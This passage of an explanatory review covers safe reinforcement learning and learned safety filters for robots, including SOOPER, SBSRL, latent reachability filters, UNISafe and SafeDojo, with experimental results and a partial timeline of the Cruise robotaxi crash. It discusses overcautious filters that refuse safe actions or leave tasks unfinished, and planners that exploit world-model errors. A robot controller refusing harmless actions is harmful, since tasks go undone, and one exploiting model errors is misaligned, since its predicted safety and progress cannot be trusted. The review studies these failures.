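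The experiments compared SOOPER with SAILR, which also hands control to a backup policy, and with CRPO and a primal-dual method, which don't guarantee safety during learning. All of them used the same model-based architecture and prior policies, so this is a fair test of SOOPER's safety rule, but it doesn't show how a model-free robot would have done. Some model-free methods also have safety guarantees. According to As and colleagues, these methods adjust a controller's settings directly and have learned safely and quickly on real machines, but they work only for simple controllers with a few settings, whereas a neural network has thousands or more.

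Another experiment tested whether the prior policy is useful for more than safety. The team halved the size of the target that a simulated robot had to reach. A robot whose fallback was a hand-written braking rule, which gives no guidance on how to reach the target, stayed within the limit but learned more slowly than SOOPER. Robots that started from scratch didn't learn the task within 200 episodes.

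The most realistic test used a fast remote-controlled car that received commands 60 times a second. It had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The team measured the harm from hitting a tyre by the car's kinetic energy, so a crash at 2 m/s counted four times as much as one at 1 m/s. The prior policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics. In five separate training runs, the car learned to get about twice as much reward as the prior policy, and the team reports that it stayed within the limit throughout. SOOPER also worked when the team trained the prior policy on about ten minutes of real driving data.

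This is impressive for a fast machine with delays in both its controls and its position measurements. But five runs are too few to show that failures are rare. Even if all five stayed within the limit, the true share of runs that exceed it could be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. The tests also used a small car and tyres, not a heavy robot near people.

### Checking a handful of sampled models

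Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) replaced the uncertainty penalty with a more direct test in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (SBSRL). Their method draws several models at random from the plausible ones and requires a policy to stay within the harm limit, minus a small margin, in every one of them. If five models predict harm of 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 1.1 for a policy, it fails a limit of 1.0 even though the average is 0.7.

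SBSRL requires that each episode be expected to provide a minimum amount of new information, instead of adding a bonus for uncertainty. If the policy with the highest reward already meets this requirement, the robot does no extra exploration. If no safe policy can meet it, there is little left to learn and exploration ends.

The theory guarantees safety only if at least one sampled model is close to the truth, which may take a huge number of samples. The required number is

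M ≥ log(δ) / log(1 − e^(−nk))

where n is again the number of state variables and k depends on the complexity of the robot's behaviour and on how close the sample must be. If k is 1.5 and δ is 0.05, a robot with two state variables needs 59 models. The race car has seven, so it would need about 109,000.

The team used 30 models in their simpler simulations and 5 in the harder ones and on the real car. They say the theorems don't cover the neural-network version used for the harder tasks. Even in the simpler simulations, they mostly used a faster sampling method that the theory doesn't cover. Their results are therefore evidence that the idea works, but they don't show that the guarantee applies.

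The evidence for SBSRL is fairly good. In five simulated tasks with 25 runs each, it stayed within the limit throughout learning and earned more reward than the other safe methods tested, including SOOPER. A standard model-based method without any caution exceeded the limit in some tasks. On the real race car, SBSRL improved on its prior policy over 75 episodes in each of three runs, while a version that checked only the average prediction caused more harm. The limit in this test allowed the car to touch the tyres lightly.

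SBSRL may be better than SOOPER, but the comparison wasn't independent. The two methods share several authors, and Andreas Krause of ETH Zurich co-authored all five papers behind the methods described here. It would be useful for another laboratory to repeat the experiments, preferably on a different kind of robot.

### Where the guarantee stops

If the ensemble underestimates its uncertainty, SOOPER can approve an action that it should reject. In the example above, if the ensemble's disagreement were a third as large as it should be, the unfamiliar action's penalty would fall from 0.60 to 0.20, its score would be 0.80 and the robot would go ahead. This is a realistic concern because the ensemble Singh tested was badly overconfident, although Wendl and colleagues found their own ensembles reliable in practice. Engineers can recalibrate a model on recorded data, but exploration takes the robot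 to places where it has none.

The smoothness assumptions are a problem because harm often comes from contact. The force on a foot changes abruptly when it touches the ground, and a hand touching a glass affects it very differently from a hand 1 mm away. In the race car experiment, the measure of harm jumps from zero to the car's full kinetic energy at the edge of a tyre, while the theorem requires it to change gradually. The method still worked, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

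Damage can invalidate the guarantee. The theory assumes that the robot's true behaviour never changes, so once the data have ruled out a model, it stays ruled out. If a leg then breaks, the correct model may be among those already discarded, and the prior policy the robot falls back on may no longer be safe. A robot that uses these methods should therefore also monitor itself for damage. If it detects any, it should stop exploring until engineers have rechecked the prior policy.

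Even when all the assumptions hold, the guarantee limits only the expected harm. "Safe in every episode" means that the policy used in each episode causes acceptable harm on average, so a single episode can still go badly. With a limit of 0.1 expected collisions per episode, a robot can have around 100 collisions in 1,000 episodes and still respect the limit. Because harm is never negative, the chance that an episode causes at least ten times the limit is at most 10%, which is little reassurance when the harm is a severe injury.

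Setting the budget to zero wouldn't solve this. The score is never negative, so it could never be below the budget, and SOOPER would follow its prior policy forever. Engineers can instead make serious accidents add more to the score. If an injury adds 1,000 and the budget is 1, the probability of an injury can be at most 0.1% per episode (ignoring discounting). But the robot then needs a very accurate model to show that any new action is safe enough. For harm that must almost never happen, it makes more sense to limit the probability of ever entering a dangerous state, as Koller and colleagues did. Wendl and colleagues and Vignola and colleagues both name this kind of limit as a goal for future work.

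Discounting can also understate harm. With γ = 0.99 and 60 steps per second, a crash after five seconds counts only about 5% as much as one at the start. Wendl's team avoided this in their reported results by adding up costs without discounting.

The 1 − δ probability covers the whole training of one robot. If δ is 0.05, a company that trains 1,000 robots this way could have up to about 50 that exceed the limit, and more if they all share a badly calibrated model. The methods also assume that training consists of separate episodes and that somebody returns the robot to a starting position each time, which doesn't happen with a household robot that learns continuously.

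Finally, the budget limits only the kinds of harm that engineers choose to count. The race car's engineers counted hitting the tyres and leaving the arena, so the car could have driven over somebody's foot without using any of its budget.

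## How can a robot anticipate harm that is hard to define?

A robot can learn from labelled camera images what a harm such as a spill looks like, then use a world model to identify situations in which it can no longer prevent one. Engineers can provide examples of spills instead of writing a formula that defines them. In the main experiments, this method made spills and collapsed towers much rarer but didn't eliminate them, and the most cautious systems often left the task unfinished.

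### Learning what a spill looks like

A robot can use distance to check for collisions and force to limit contact, but neither measurement captures whether sweets will fall out of an open bag when the robot lifts it. That depends on where the robot grips the bag, how fast it pulls, how the paper folds and where the sweets lie inside, which the cameras can't see. Anyone can tell from a picture, though, whether sweets have spilled onto the table.

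Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a safety filter on this kind of judgement. It uses three learned parts:

1. An encoder compresses the camera images and joint readings into a shorter list of numbers, called the latent state. For a simulated car, it reduced a colour image of 49,152 numbers to a latent state of 544.
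2. A transition model takes the latent state and a proposed action and predicts the next latent state. It can use its own prediction as the next input, so it can follow a plan for many steps while the robot stays still. Researchers call this imagination.
3. A failure classifier gives each latent state a margin, ℓ, which is positive if the state looks safe and negative if something has already gone wrong.

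The encoder and the transition model together form the world model. To train it for a real arm, the team recorded 1,300 short sequences with a bag of Skittles sweets. The arm moved at random in 1,000 of them, picked up the bag safely in 150, and spilled some sweets in the other 150. A researcher labeled the failures by marking the frame in each recording where the spill began, which took about two and a half hours.

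The margin is only a score, so a margin of 0.6 doesn't mean that the bag is 0.6 cm from spilling. The method also needs real or simulated examples of the harm. It is easy to collect 150 real examples of a robot spilling a bag of sweets, but not of a robot scalding someone.

### Finding the point of no return

The classifier detects a failure only once it is visible, which is too late to prevent it. If the arm yanks up the closed end of the bag, the sweets start sliding before any fall out. The picture still looks safe at that moment, but slowing down or turning the bag would no longer prevent a spill.

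Reachability analysis finds such states. It gives every state s a safety value V(s):

V(s) = min { ℓ(s), max over actions a of V(next state after a) }

A state's value is the smaller of its own margin and the best value the robot can reach next. The rule takes the maximum over actions because the robot chooses its actions. It takes the minimum because a good outcome later doesn't undo a failure now.

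Suppose the arm has just yanked the bag. Nothing has fallen out yet, so the margin is +2. But every available action leads to a state with sweets on the table, where the margin and the value are both −1. The value of the present state is therefore min(2, −1) = −1, which means the robot can no longer avoid a spill.

One step earlier, the margin was +2. Pulling harder led to the lost state, with value −1, and lowering the bag led to a state with value +1. The value of this earlier state was min(2, max(−1, 1)) = +1, so the robot could still prevent the spill by lowering the bag. This rule depends only on the worst moment the robot can't avoid, whereas SOOPER's fallback rule compares the total expected harm with a budget.

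A latent state has far too many numbers for software to check a grid of states, as it did for the pendulum, so Nakamura and colleagues used reinforcement learning inside the world model. One network learned to estimate V, and for the arm another learned a safety policy, which picks the action with the highest value. (They also discounted the future very slightly, which makes the learning converge. With their discount factor of 0.9999, the −1 in the example becomes −0.9997.)

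The first test used a simulated car that had to avoid an obstacle, because the exact answer could be calculated for comparison. Working from images, the safety policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of the 250 starting positions where this was possible. A policy that received the car's true position succeeded from 246, so learning from images reduced performance only slightly in this simple case.

### Checking one action at a time

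At run time, a program or a human operator proposes an action, and the world model predicts the next latent state. If that state's value is above a threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the safety policy takes over for that step. The threshold should be zero in theory, but the team used 0.3 on the real arm to allow for errors and delays. The arm repeated this check 15 times a second.

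In a simulated test, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over, so an ordinary collision test would have been useless. In one sequence, the safety value turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, but the classifier detected the failure only at step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 starting positions, the filter reduced the number of runs with a fallen block from 18 (36%) to 10 (20%) and raised the share of safe successes from 64% to 80%. A difference of eight runs is encouraging but not conclusive.

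The result with the Skittles was stronger. The team deliberately trained a bad controller on demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed from the inside. With an open bag, this controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs and often emptied most of the bag. The filter reduced this to 4 of 15 runs, three of which spilled only a single sweet. A good controller spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter didn't interfere with it.

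The same filter worked for a human operator. It stopped the operator from pulling the closed end up sharply, slowed sideways swings, and didn't interfere when the operator held the bag by its open end. It kept working with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table. But it failed with bags of plain and peanut M&M's, which are stiffer and weigh a different amount. The encoder probably recognized them as bags of sweets, but the transition model still predicted that they would move like Skittles bags.

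### The car that escapes in imagination

A filter of this kind can fail even when the classifier is right, because the world model may predict an escape that is physically impossible. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with a simulated car. The world model's training data contained no drives into one of two forbidden areas. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove into that area, the imagined car suddenly jumped to a safe place.

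Like the planners described earlier, the reachability rule favours actions whose outcomes the model overestimates. If the model correctly predicts that nine actions lead to a value of −1 but wrongly predicts that a tenth leads to +2, the best reachable value becomes +2, and this one error makes a state with no escape look safe.

The data include the safe place the car jumps to but not the jump itself, so checking whether the predicted state looks familiar wouldn't catch the error. Seo and colleagues' method, UNISafe, therefore measures uncertainty about each transition, meaning a state together with an action. It trains five or ten small networks to predict the next latent state and uses their disagreement as the uncertainty u, after subtracting the randomness that each network predicts by itself.

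UNISafe then treats high uncertainty as a failure in its own right. It replaces the classifier's margin with

new margin = min { ℓ, κ(ε − u) }

where ε is the highest acceptable uncertainty and κ is a positive scaling factor. If ℓ is +2, ε is 0.5, u is 0.8 and κ is 1, the new margin is −0.3, so the transition counts as a failure even though the predicted state looks safe. The reachability rule applies to this margin too. The robot therefore avoids unfamiliar transitions, and also states from which it couldn't help entering one.

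### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

UNISafe sets the threshold ε by conformal prediction, which uses past examples to choose a value with a known error rate on new examples of the same kind.

For a real arm playing Jenga, a game in which players pull blocks out of a tower without toppling it, the team kept 30 recordings out of training. For each recording, they found the level that 90% of its uncertainty scores stayed below. They used the 28th smallest of these 30 levels as ε.

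If the robot makes a new recording under the same conditions, that recording's level is equally likely to fall in any of the 31 possible positions among the other 30. The chance that it is no higher than the 28th is therefore at least 28/31, or about 90%. The team can expect the filter to flag no more than 10% of the steps as unfamiliar in at least 90% of such recordings.

This guarantee limits false alarms but not missed dangers. It covers only familiar situations because nobody has a representative sample of unfamiliar ones. An ensemble whose networks always agreed with each other would pass the calibration without ever detecting a danger.

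The calibrated threshold worked well for the simulated car. The filter correctly recognized 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. When the team raised the threshold by 0.3, the filter recognized only 43% of unsafe states, and when they lowered it by 0.3, it recognized 85% of safe states.

### Results with blocks and a Jenga tower

In another test, the car's training data contained 1,000 careful drives and only 50 random ones. The earlier filter classified 30% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. From 181 difficult starting positions, the earlier filter kept the car safe 63% of the time and UNISafe 82%. The advantage disappeared when the team added 500 random drives, some of which entered the dangerous area. Treating uncertainty as a failure seems to help mainly when examples of danger are scarce, as they usually are on real robots.

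The team then had a simulated arm try to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one, repeating the task from 1,000 starting positions. A variant of UNISafe used the total spread of the ensemble's predictions, without separating the spread caused by lack of data from the spread caused by randomness.

| | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
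| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Filter by Nakamura and colleagues | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with total spread | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate but overrode more than a third of all actions. The variant was slightly safer but completed far fewer tasks. Switching to it would prevent 2 failures per 100 runs but reduce successes by 18, so it would be worthwhile only if preventing one failure justified completing nine fewer tasks.

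On the real arm, the team replayed 50 recorded movements that had made the Jenga tower collapse. The tower still collapsed in 82% of the replays with the earlier filter, but in 8% with UNISafe, which overrode 19% of the actions. However, every replay was a known failure, so a filter that froze the arm might have scored just as well. The team also let a person play with UNISafe switched on, and the person could still tilt and pull out blocks carefully, but the team did not report how often UNISafe blocked harmless moves.

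### Confident errors

Ensemble disagreement can still miss errors. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery patch that made a simulated car go 1.5 times as fast as in training. UNISafe's networks had all learned the old speed, so they all made the same wrong prediction, and the car crashed. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026), an ordinary latent filter had a similar problem in a simulated pouring task. Its prediction was too optimistic, so it intervened too late.

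Cao and Bansal's own filter measures the error directly by comparing the predicted latent state, after each step, with the one the encoder infers from the new camera image. It uses recent errors to estimate how far off the next prediction might be, then searches within that distance for the state with the lowest safety value. For example, if the predicted state has a value of 0.5 but a state within that distance has a value of −0.1, the safety policy takes over.

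They tested this on a real arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. In 480 runs, they replayed successful and failed throws with the new filter and three others. All four prevented many failures under normal conditions. When the camera images were delayed, the new filter still prevented many failures, twice as many as the best of the others. It is not a complete solution, because it can respond to a wrong prediction only after the robot has made one. To reduce this risk, the filter starts each run at its most cautious and becomes less cautious as the robot makes more good predictions.

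### Practising in imagination

A robot can also learn to avoid harm by training with a world model, instead of having its actions corrected one by one. *SafeDojo* (2026) does this for vision-language-action models. The robot's controller proposes 16 ways of carrying out an instruction, and a world model generates a video of each. One network scores task progress in the imagined frames, and another predicts the probability of touching an obstacle at each step. Training then makes the more successful and less dangerous attempts more likely.

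Like the primal-dual methods described earlier, the method adjusts the penalty for harm during training, but harm exceeds the limit only in imagined videos. The world model needed examples of collisions, but these all came from a simulator. For each real task, the developers added only 50 demonstrations, none of which included a collision.

The main measure was the safe-success rate, the share of runs in which the robot finished the task without touching an obstacle. The strongest competitor was SafeVLA, which trains under a limit on harm without using a world model.

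| | SafeDojo | SafeVLA | Starting controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, obstacles near the target | 53.25% | 45.00% | 39.00% |
| Simulation, obstacles in new places along the path | 49.62% | 49.50% | 43.38% |
| Real Franka arms, five tasks | 70% | 36% | 10% |

The advantage in simulation disappeared when the obstacles were in places the robots hadn't practised with. The real-world result is much better, but it comes from only 10 trials per task. The method also seems sensitive to its settings. On one simulated task, the safe-success rate ranged from 26% to 58% depending on the initial penalty for harm, and the developers used the value that gave 58%.

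SafeDojo learned only to avoid touching obstacles, a harm that engineers can define fairly easily. In principle, the same training could use labelled spills, but nobody has shown this yet. SafeDojo also gives the robot no safety check at run time. Wang and colleagues point out that a controller trained in imagination may stop using the world model once deployed, yet keep any biases it learned from the model. If the imagined videos contained impossible escapes, the controller may have learned to rely on them, with no filter to stop it. Combining this training with a run-time filter seems sensible, since the filter would have fewer actions to correct.

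### How often do filters stop harmless actions?

Few studies measure this directly. The share of actions that a filter overrides is a poor substitute, because some of those actions would have caused harm. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) therefore labelled every action in a simulated maze by its outcome. A ball had to reach a goal without touching the walls or a block, and it braked whenever the filter overrode an action.

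They compared three filters that used different latent states, and applied conformal prediction in the opposite direction from UNISafe. They set each threshold from examples of dangerous actions so that the filter would accept at most about 2% of them. This limits missed dangers but not false alarms, so the filters could differ widely in how many safe actions they rejected.

| Latent state used by the filter | Safe actions refused | Runs stopped before the goal | Goals reached |
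|---|---|---|---|
| World model trained only to predict | 30% | 61% | 39% |
| World model also trained on safety labels | 32% | 68% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 16% | 22% | 72% |

Without any filter, the ball also reached 72% of the goals, but 48% of runs ended in a collision, compared with 7% with the third filter. The version of the filter used in these runs blocked a slightly higher share of safe actions, 19%. So a filter can prevent most collisions without reducing the number of completed tasks.

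The first two filters were worse because their latent states had lost nearly all information about the block, although it was visible in the camera images. To show this, Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. The first filter blocked both the safe and the dangerous push in 484 pairs and allowed both in the other 116. The third filter was right about both scenes in 86% of the pairs.

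Much of this over-caution therefore came from missing information, and a better encoder reduced it without making the filter accept more dangerous actions. Adjusting the threshold only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. When the team allowed the filters to accept 0.2% of dangerous actions, the first filter refused 67% of safe actions and the third refused 28%. These numbers come from one simple maze, so they are a poor guide to how often a filter would stop a real arm.

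A precise description of the surroundings doesn't prevent over-caution either. In the SafeDojo experiments, a filter called AEGIS used hand-written geometric rules to keep the arm away from obstacles. With obstacles near the target, AEGIS avoided collisions in about 82% of runs but finished only 32% of its tasks, while SafeDojo avoided collisions in 73% of runs and finished 64.5% of its tasks. AEGIS never managed to put a mug on a plate and a pudding beside it, although it didn't touch an obstacle in any of those attempts.

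*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a review of robot manipulation, describes latent filters as valuable safeguards even without strict guarantees, but warns that sudden overrides can disrupt a task. Newer filters are designed to adjust the proposed action smoothly instead of replacing it.

### When no safe action is known

If every available action has a negative value, then according to its model, the robot can't avoid failure. The safety policy still picks the action with the highest value, which may reduce the damage. This may be why most of the filtered Skittles failures involved only one sweet.

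Seo and colleagues added a rule for when the robot can't predict the result of any action. If the result of even the safety policy's action is too uncertain, the robot halts and asks a person for help. In the Jenga task, the robot carried on when the team changed the colour of the target block, because its predictions remained reliable. It halted when the scene looked very different from the training images.

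As with a damaged robot, though, stopping isn't always safe. Mootz and colleagues' guarantee depends on braking being safe from wherever the ball is, an assumption they checked in 2,500 simulated runs. A robot in a kitchen would need a similar check for each kind of task, before it reached a position where it could only stop.

A robot can also get stuck without formally halting. In Cao and Bansal's simulation of an arm placing a globe on a shelf next to a vase, UNISafe kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar, so the safety policy kept taking over and the arm stalled. When conditions differed from training, UNISafe had the lowest failure rate of all the filters but often left the task unfinished. Cao and Bansal argue that an unfinished task is less harmful than a failure, because the robot can try again later but can't repair a broken vase. That holds for placing a globe on a shelf, but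 not for a robot that stops halfway through helping someone out of bed.

Their own filter also left more tasks unfinished than some of the others because the controller had never learned to continue after the safety policy moved the arm back to a safe position. Engineers can probably fix this by adding such interruptions to the controller's training data, which should let the robot finish more tasks without making the filter less strict.

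## What happens when the self-model is wrong?

A robot with a wrong self-model can predict that a harmful movement is safe and choose it, and a safety filter that uses the same model will probably let the movement through. The error can come from bad training images, small mistakes that add up over a long prediction, undetected damage, or a hazard the sensors can't measure. A planner can make a modest error much worse by searching for actions the model wrongly rates highly. Researchers have found partial remedies for most of these problems, but many of the remedies need better data or sensors, or make the robot more cautious.

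### Blurred and noisy images

In *Robust Visual Embodiment*, Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025) tested how poor images affect the single-camera method of Hu, Lin and Lipson, which learns an arm's shape from its silhouette. They took the original images and 12,000 new ones of a similar 3D-printed arm, then added blur, scattered black and white pixels like those from a faulty sensor, or the fine grain typical of dim light.

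Each defect raised the error in the predicted shape to three to five times its normal level. If the normal error was about 0.005, which fits the study's other figures, noisy images raised it to between 0.015 and 0.025. Looking up the nearest recorded example gave an error of 0.010, and picking a shape at random gave 0.028. With noisy images, the learned model was therefore probably less accurate than the simple lookup.

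To reduce the error, the team cleaned the images with a different filter for each defect. The filter for scattered pixels, for example, replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours. This brought the error down to between 0.0054 and 0.0064, close to its normal level. But the team knew which filter to use because they had added the defects themselves. A robot in a dim, dusty workshop might have all three defects in its images at once and would have to identify them before filtering.

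Cluttered backgrounds were a separate problem, because the original method finds the robot by its colour against a white background. With leaves, pigeons or laboratory equipment behind the arm, the overlap between the detected and true outlines was only 0.15 to 0.25, where 1 is a perfect match. A network trained to recognize the robot raised this to between 0.67 and 0.71. At 0.67, a third of the area covered by the two outlines still belongs to only one of them, although the team calls one of these results "fully accurate". The humanoid study showed that wrong outlines in the training data can badly distort a self-model.

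Rezvani and colleagues also say that noise affects planning and damage recovery, but they report figures only for shapes and outlines. Some effects are easy to foresee. The planner will reject safe routes if noise makes the predicted arm too thick, and it may approve routes that cause collisions if noise makes the arm too thin. A noisy image could also differ from the prediction as much as an image of a bent link would, setting off a false damage alarm. If the robot then retrained on the noisy images, it would replace a good self-model with a bad one.

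### Small errors that grow

Even with clean data, a model that is wrong by 1 mm per step can be wrong by more than a metre after 50 steps, because each prediction starts from the one before.

Let dₜ be the distance between the predicted and true states after t steps. In the next step, the model adds a new error of at most e. The existing error also changes, because the real robot responds differently from a slightly different starting point. If the sensitivity L is the most by which one step can multiply the distance between two states, then

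dₜ₊₁ ≤ L dₜ + e

If the first state is exactly right, the error is at most e after one step, e + Le after two, and e + Le + L²e after three. After H steps, this gives

d_H ≤ e(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = e(L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

When L is exactly 1, the last expression divides by zero, but the sum before it is simply eH. With e = 1 mm, the bounds are:

| Sensitivity L | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
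|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.1 mm | 6.5 mm | 9.9 mm |
| 1 | 5 mm | 10 mm | 50 mm |
| 1.1 | 6.1 mm | 15.9 mm | 1.16 m |

Sensitivity is typically below 1 for an arm whose motors keep pulling it back to the commanded pose, and above 1 for a robot that is tipping over, because a slightly larger lean makes it fall faster. Contact can raise sensitivity even further, since a millimetre's difference in a foot's height can determine whether it clears a step or catches on it.

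The bound describes the worst case, in which every error is in the same direction. With L = 1 and 50 independent random errors of about 1 mm, the total would typically be only about 7 mm. But model errors are often systematic. For example, a model that doesn't account for a slipping foot will overestimate the robot's progress at every step.

Predicting fewer steps ahead can lower the error bound more than improving the model does. At L = 1.1, halving the one-step error lowers the bound on the error after 50 steps to 0.58 m, while predicting only 42 steps with the original model gives a bound of 0.54 m.

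Frequent correction helps even more. If the robot measures its true state every five steps and restarts its prediction from there, the error has at most five steps to grow. If each measurement is off by up to 2 mm, and that error can grow to 3.2 mm in five steps, the total error stays below 9.4 mm however long the task lasts.

However, a robot can't correct an error in a movement it hasn't made yet. If it needs 10 steps to stop, it has to predict at least 10 steps ahead to avoid a collision. At L = 1.1, it would need a safety margin of about 16 mm, plus an allowance for measurement error.

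### Plans that exploit the model's mistakes

Planners tend to pick actions whose results the model overestimates, and a longer search makes this worse. Suppose 100 commands would each move a legged robot forward by 10 cm. If the model's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the highest of the 100 predictions will be about 12.5 cm on average. With 10,000 such commands, it will be about 13.9 cm, but the robot will still move 10 cm. If some of the overestimated commands perform badly, a longer search can also make the real result worse.

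Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this in simulation. In one task, an agent had to move through a door in a wall to reach a goal in another room. The planner sampled 300 sequences of actions and used a world model to predict where each would lead. It then kept the 30 with the best predicted results, sampled new sequences around them, and repeated this for 30 rounds. The researchers ran the current plan in the simulator after every round to see whether it worked.

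The plan solved a peak of 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds, then 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60, although the predicted result kept improving. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner that the researchers tested, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems solved earlier. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

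In the door task, Tian and colleagues traced the failures to an error in the training data. The agent in the images moved two units for each unit of action, but the recorded positions changed by only one. The world model therefore underestimated how far the agent's actions would move it, so the planner chose actions that were too large. The model's error on held-out data looked normal. Failing plans also had predicted results about as good as those of successful plans, so the predictions couldn't be used to tell which plans would fail.

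Their remedy, the round-trip check, uses a second, small network to compare each plan with its own predicted result. The network looks at two successive predicted states and estimates the sum of the five actions between them. (It estimates only the sum because many different sequences of five actions lead to the same place.) If the plan's actions add up to 10 units but the predicted states look like the result of 5, the planner adds a penalty for the mismatch. The check added at most 3.1% to the planning time. On the door task, it did better than the other remedies that kept the original model:

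| Remedy | Problems solved by the final plan |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Keep actions within the range of the training data | 52% |
| Stop the search at its best round | 56% |
| Penalize disagreement among five models | 61% |
| Round-trip check | 76% |
| Retrain on corrected positions | 82–85% |

Correcting the data worked best, but someone first has to discover the errors. The round-trip check doesn't require this, but it isn't worth using everywhere. In one block-pushing task where the planner rarely lost a good plan, success fell from 67% to 52% with the check.

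Replanning also fixed much of the problem. When the agent in the door task used short searches and could make a second plan, it solved 88% of the problems without the check and 89% with it. In a task where an arm had to move a cube, the check still helped, raising success from 70% to 81%. But a second plan can't undo a collision, and neither can the feedback that helped the 2019 arm pick up balls.

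Another remedy is to train the model on the mistakes that planning exposes. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) explains that planning takes a world model into states that were rare in its training data, where its errors are large. The method runs the planner, corrects the resulting trajectories, and retrains the model on them. This addresses the cause directly, but on a physical robot it could mean carrying out some of the bad plans, so the method needs the same precautions as motor babbling.

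Safety filters that search for the best way out have the same weakness, as in the example of the simulated car whose model predicted an escape that didn't exist. A pessimistic planner is partly protected because it checks the worst plausible model.

### Hazards the camera can't show

A robot can't predict a hazard from images that contain no sign of it. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested this with a real arm holding a pan of wax on a hotplate. The wax counted as overheated above 72 °C. The arm's usual controller held the pan still, so the safety filter had to lift the pan before the wax overheated.

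The robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials when the filter used both an ordinary camera and a heat camera, but failed in 17 of 20 when the filter used only the ordinary camera. The ordinary images show some evidence of heat, because wax visibly melts, but not enough for the filter to work reliably.

The usual measure of accuracy partly hid this problem. The wax was safe in most images, so a classifier could score well by nearly always predicting "safe". A simple classifier that used the ordinary camera was right about overheating 87% of the time, but when Kim and colleagues gave the safe and unsafe cases equal weight, its accuracy fell to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. With the heat camera, accuracy was 98% by the same equal-weight measure.

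The team then trained another world model to predict heat images from ordinary ones, so that the robot needed the heat camera only during training. With this model, the arm lifted the pan in all 20 trials. Ordinary images still didn't show the temperature accurately, so the filter acted earlier than necessary and at less consistent temperatures. But the model had apparently learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating. The filter trained only on ordinary images also often took over before the wax overheated, but then left the pan on the hotplate. A robot therefore has to predict both the danger and the effect of its protective action.

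In a second test, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera could show spilled rice but not whether the bottle was full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused spills. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake only once.

Kim and colleagues used conformal prediction to limit missed spills to about 12%. To meet that limit, the camera-only filter had to stop any movement with a predicted spill probability above 2%, while the filter with touch could allow movements up to 24%. Each filter let the full bottle spill in 7 of 50 runs. With an empty bottle, the camera-only filter allowed 18% of pours, and the filter with touch allowed 60%. Calibration can therefore make up for a missing sense, but the robot has to refuse many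 harmless actions.

The same experiment shows how to find some of these gaps in advance. Engineers can add a temporary sensor during testing and see whether it improves predictions of harm. But they have to suspect the hazard first to know which sensor to add.

### When every model makes the same mistake

The models in an ensemble disagree only where their errors differ, so their disagreement can't reveal an error they all share. If every model leaves out a tool in the robot's hand, for example, training 100 models instead of five won't reveal the mistake.

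The door task provides some evidence of this. Penalizing disagreement among five models raised success from 39% to 61%, so the models evidently made some different mistakes. But the round-trip check reached 76%, and correcting the positions reached at least 82%. Presumably, all five models learned the wrong scale from the same positions and so couldn't disagree about it. The evidence is indirect because the experiment didn't measure how often the models agreed on a wrong prediction. Cao and Bansal's slippery patch is a clearer example, since all the models made the same wrong prediction there.

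Wang and colleagues describe a similar risk in systems that use one network both to predict the future and to choose or evaluate actions. If the predictor and the evaluator learn from the same data, one gap in the data can cause errors in both. Wang and colleagues argue that a model's favourable rating of a robot's behaviour is evidence only to the extent that the model is independent of the robot's own software.

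Engineers can make the models in an ensemble more independent of each other by training them on different data or giving them different sensors. For example, the camera-only wax filter could have had a second model that used the heat camera.

### A robotaxi that misjudged a collision

Two well-documented accidents show how a protective action can cause harm when a machine's estimate of its situation is wrong. Both were errors of state estimation rather than failures of a learned self-model. In each, an engineered system incorrectly inferred its position, or what was happening to it, from its sensor readings.

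The first happened in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while pulling over. She survived with injuries.

The two companies commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which drew on a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Cruise (2024) filed the law firm's report with a California regulator. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), a safety engineer combined the findings of both firms into one timeline:

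| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane, where immediate braking would still have avoided her |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software wrongly detects a side impact |
| 1.78 | The taxi comes to a brief stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body is resisting the movement |
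| 5.8 | The wheel slip triggers a mode that slows the taxi to a stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest |

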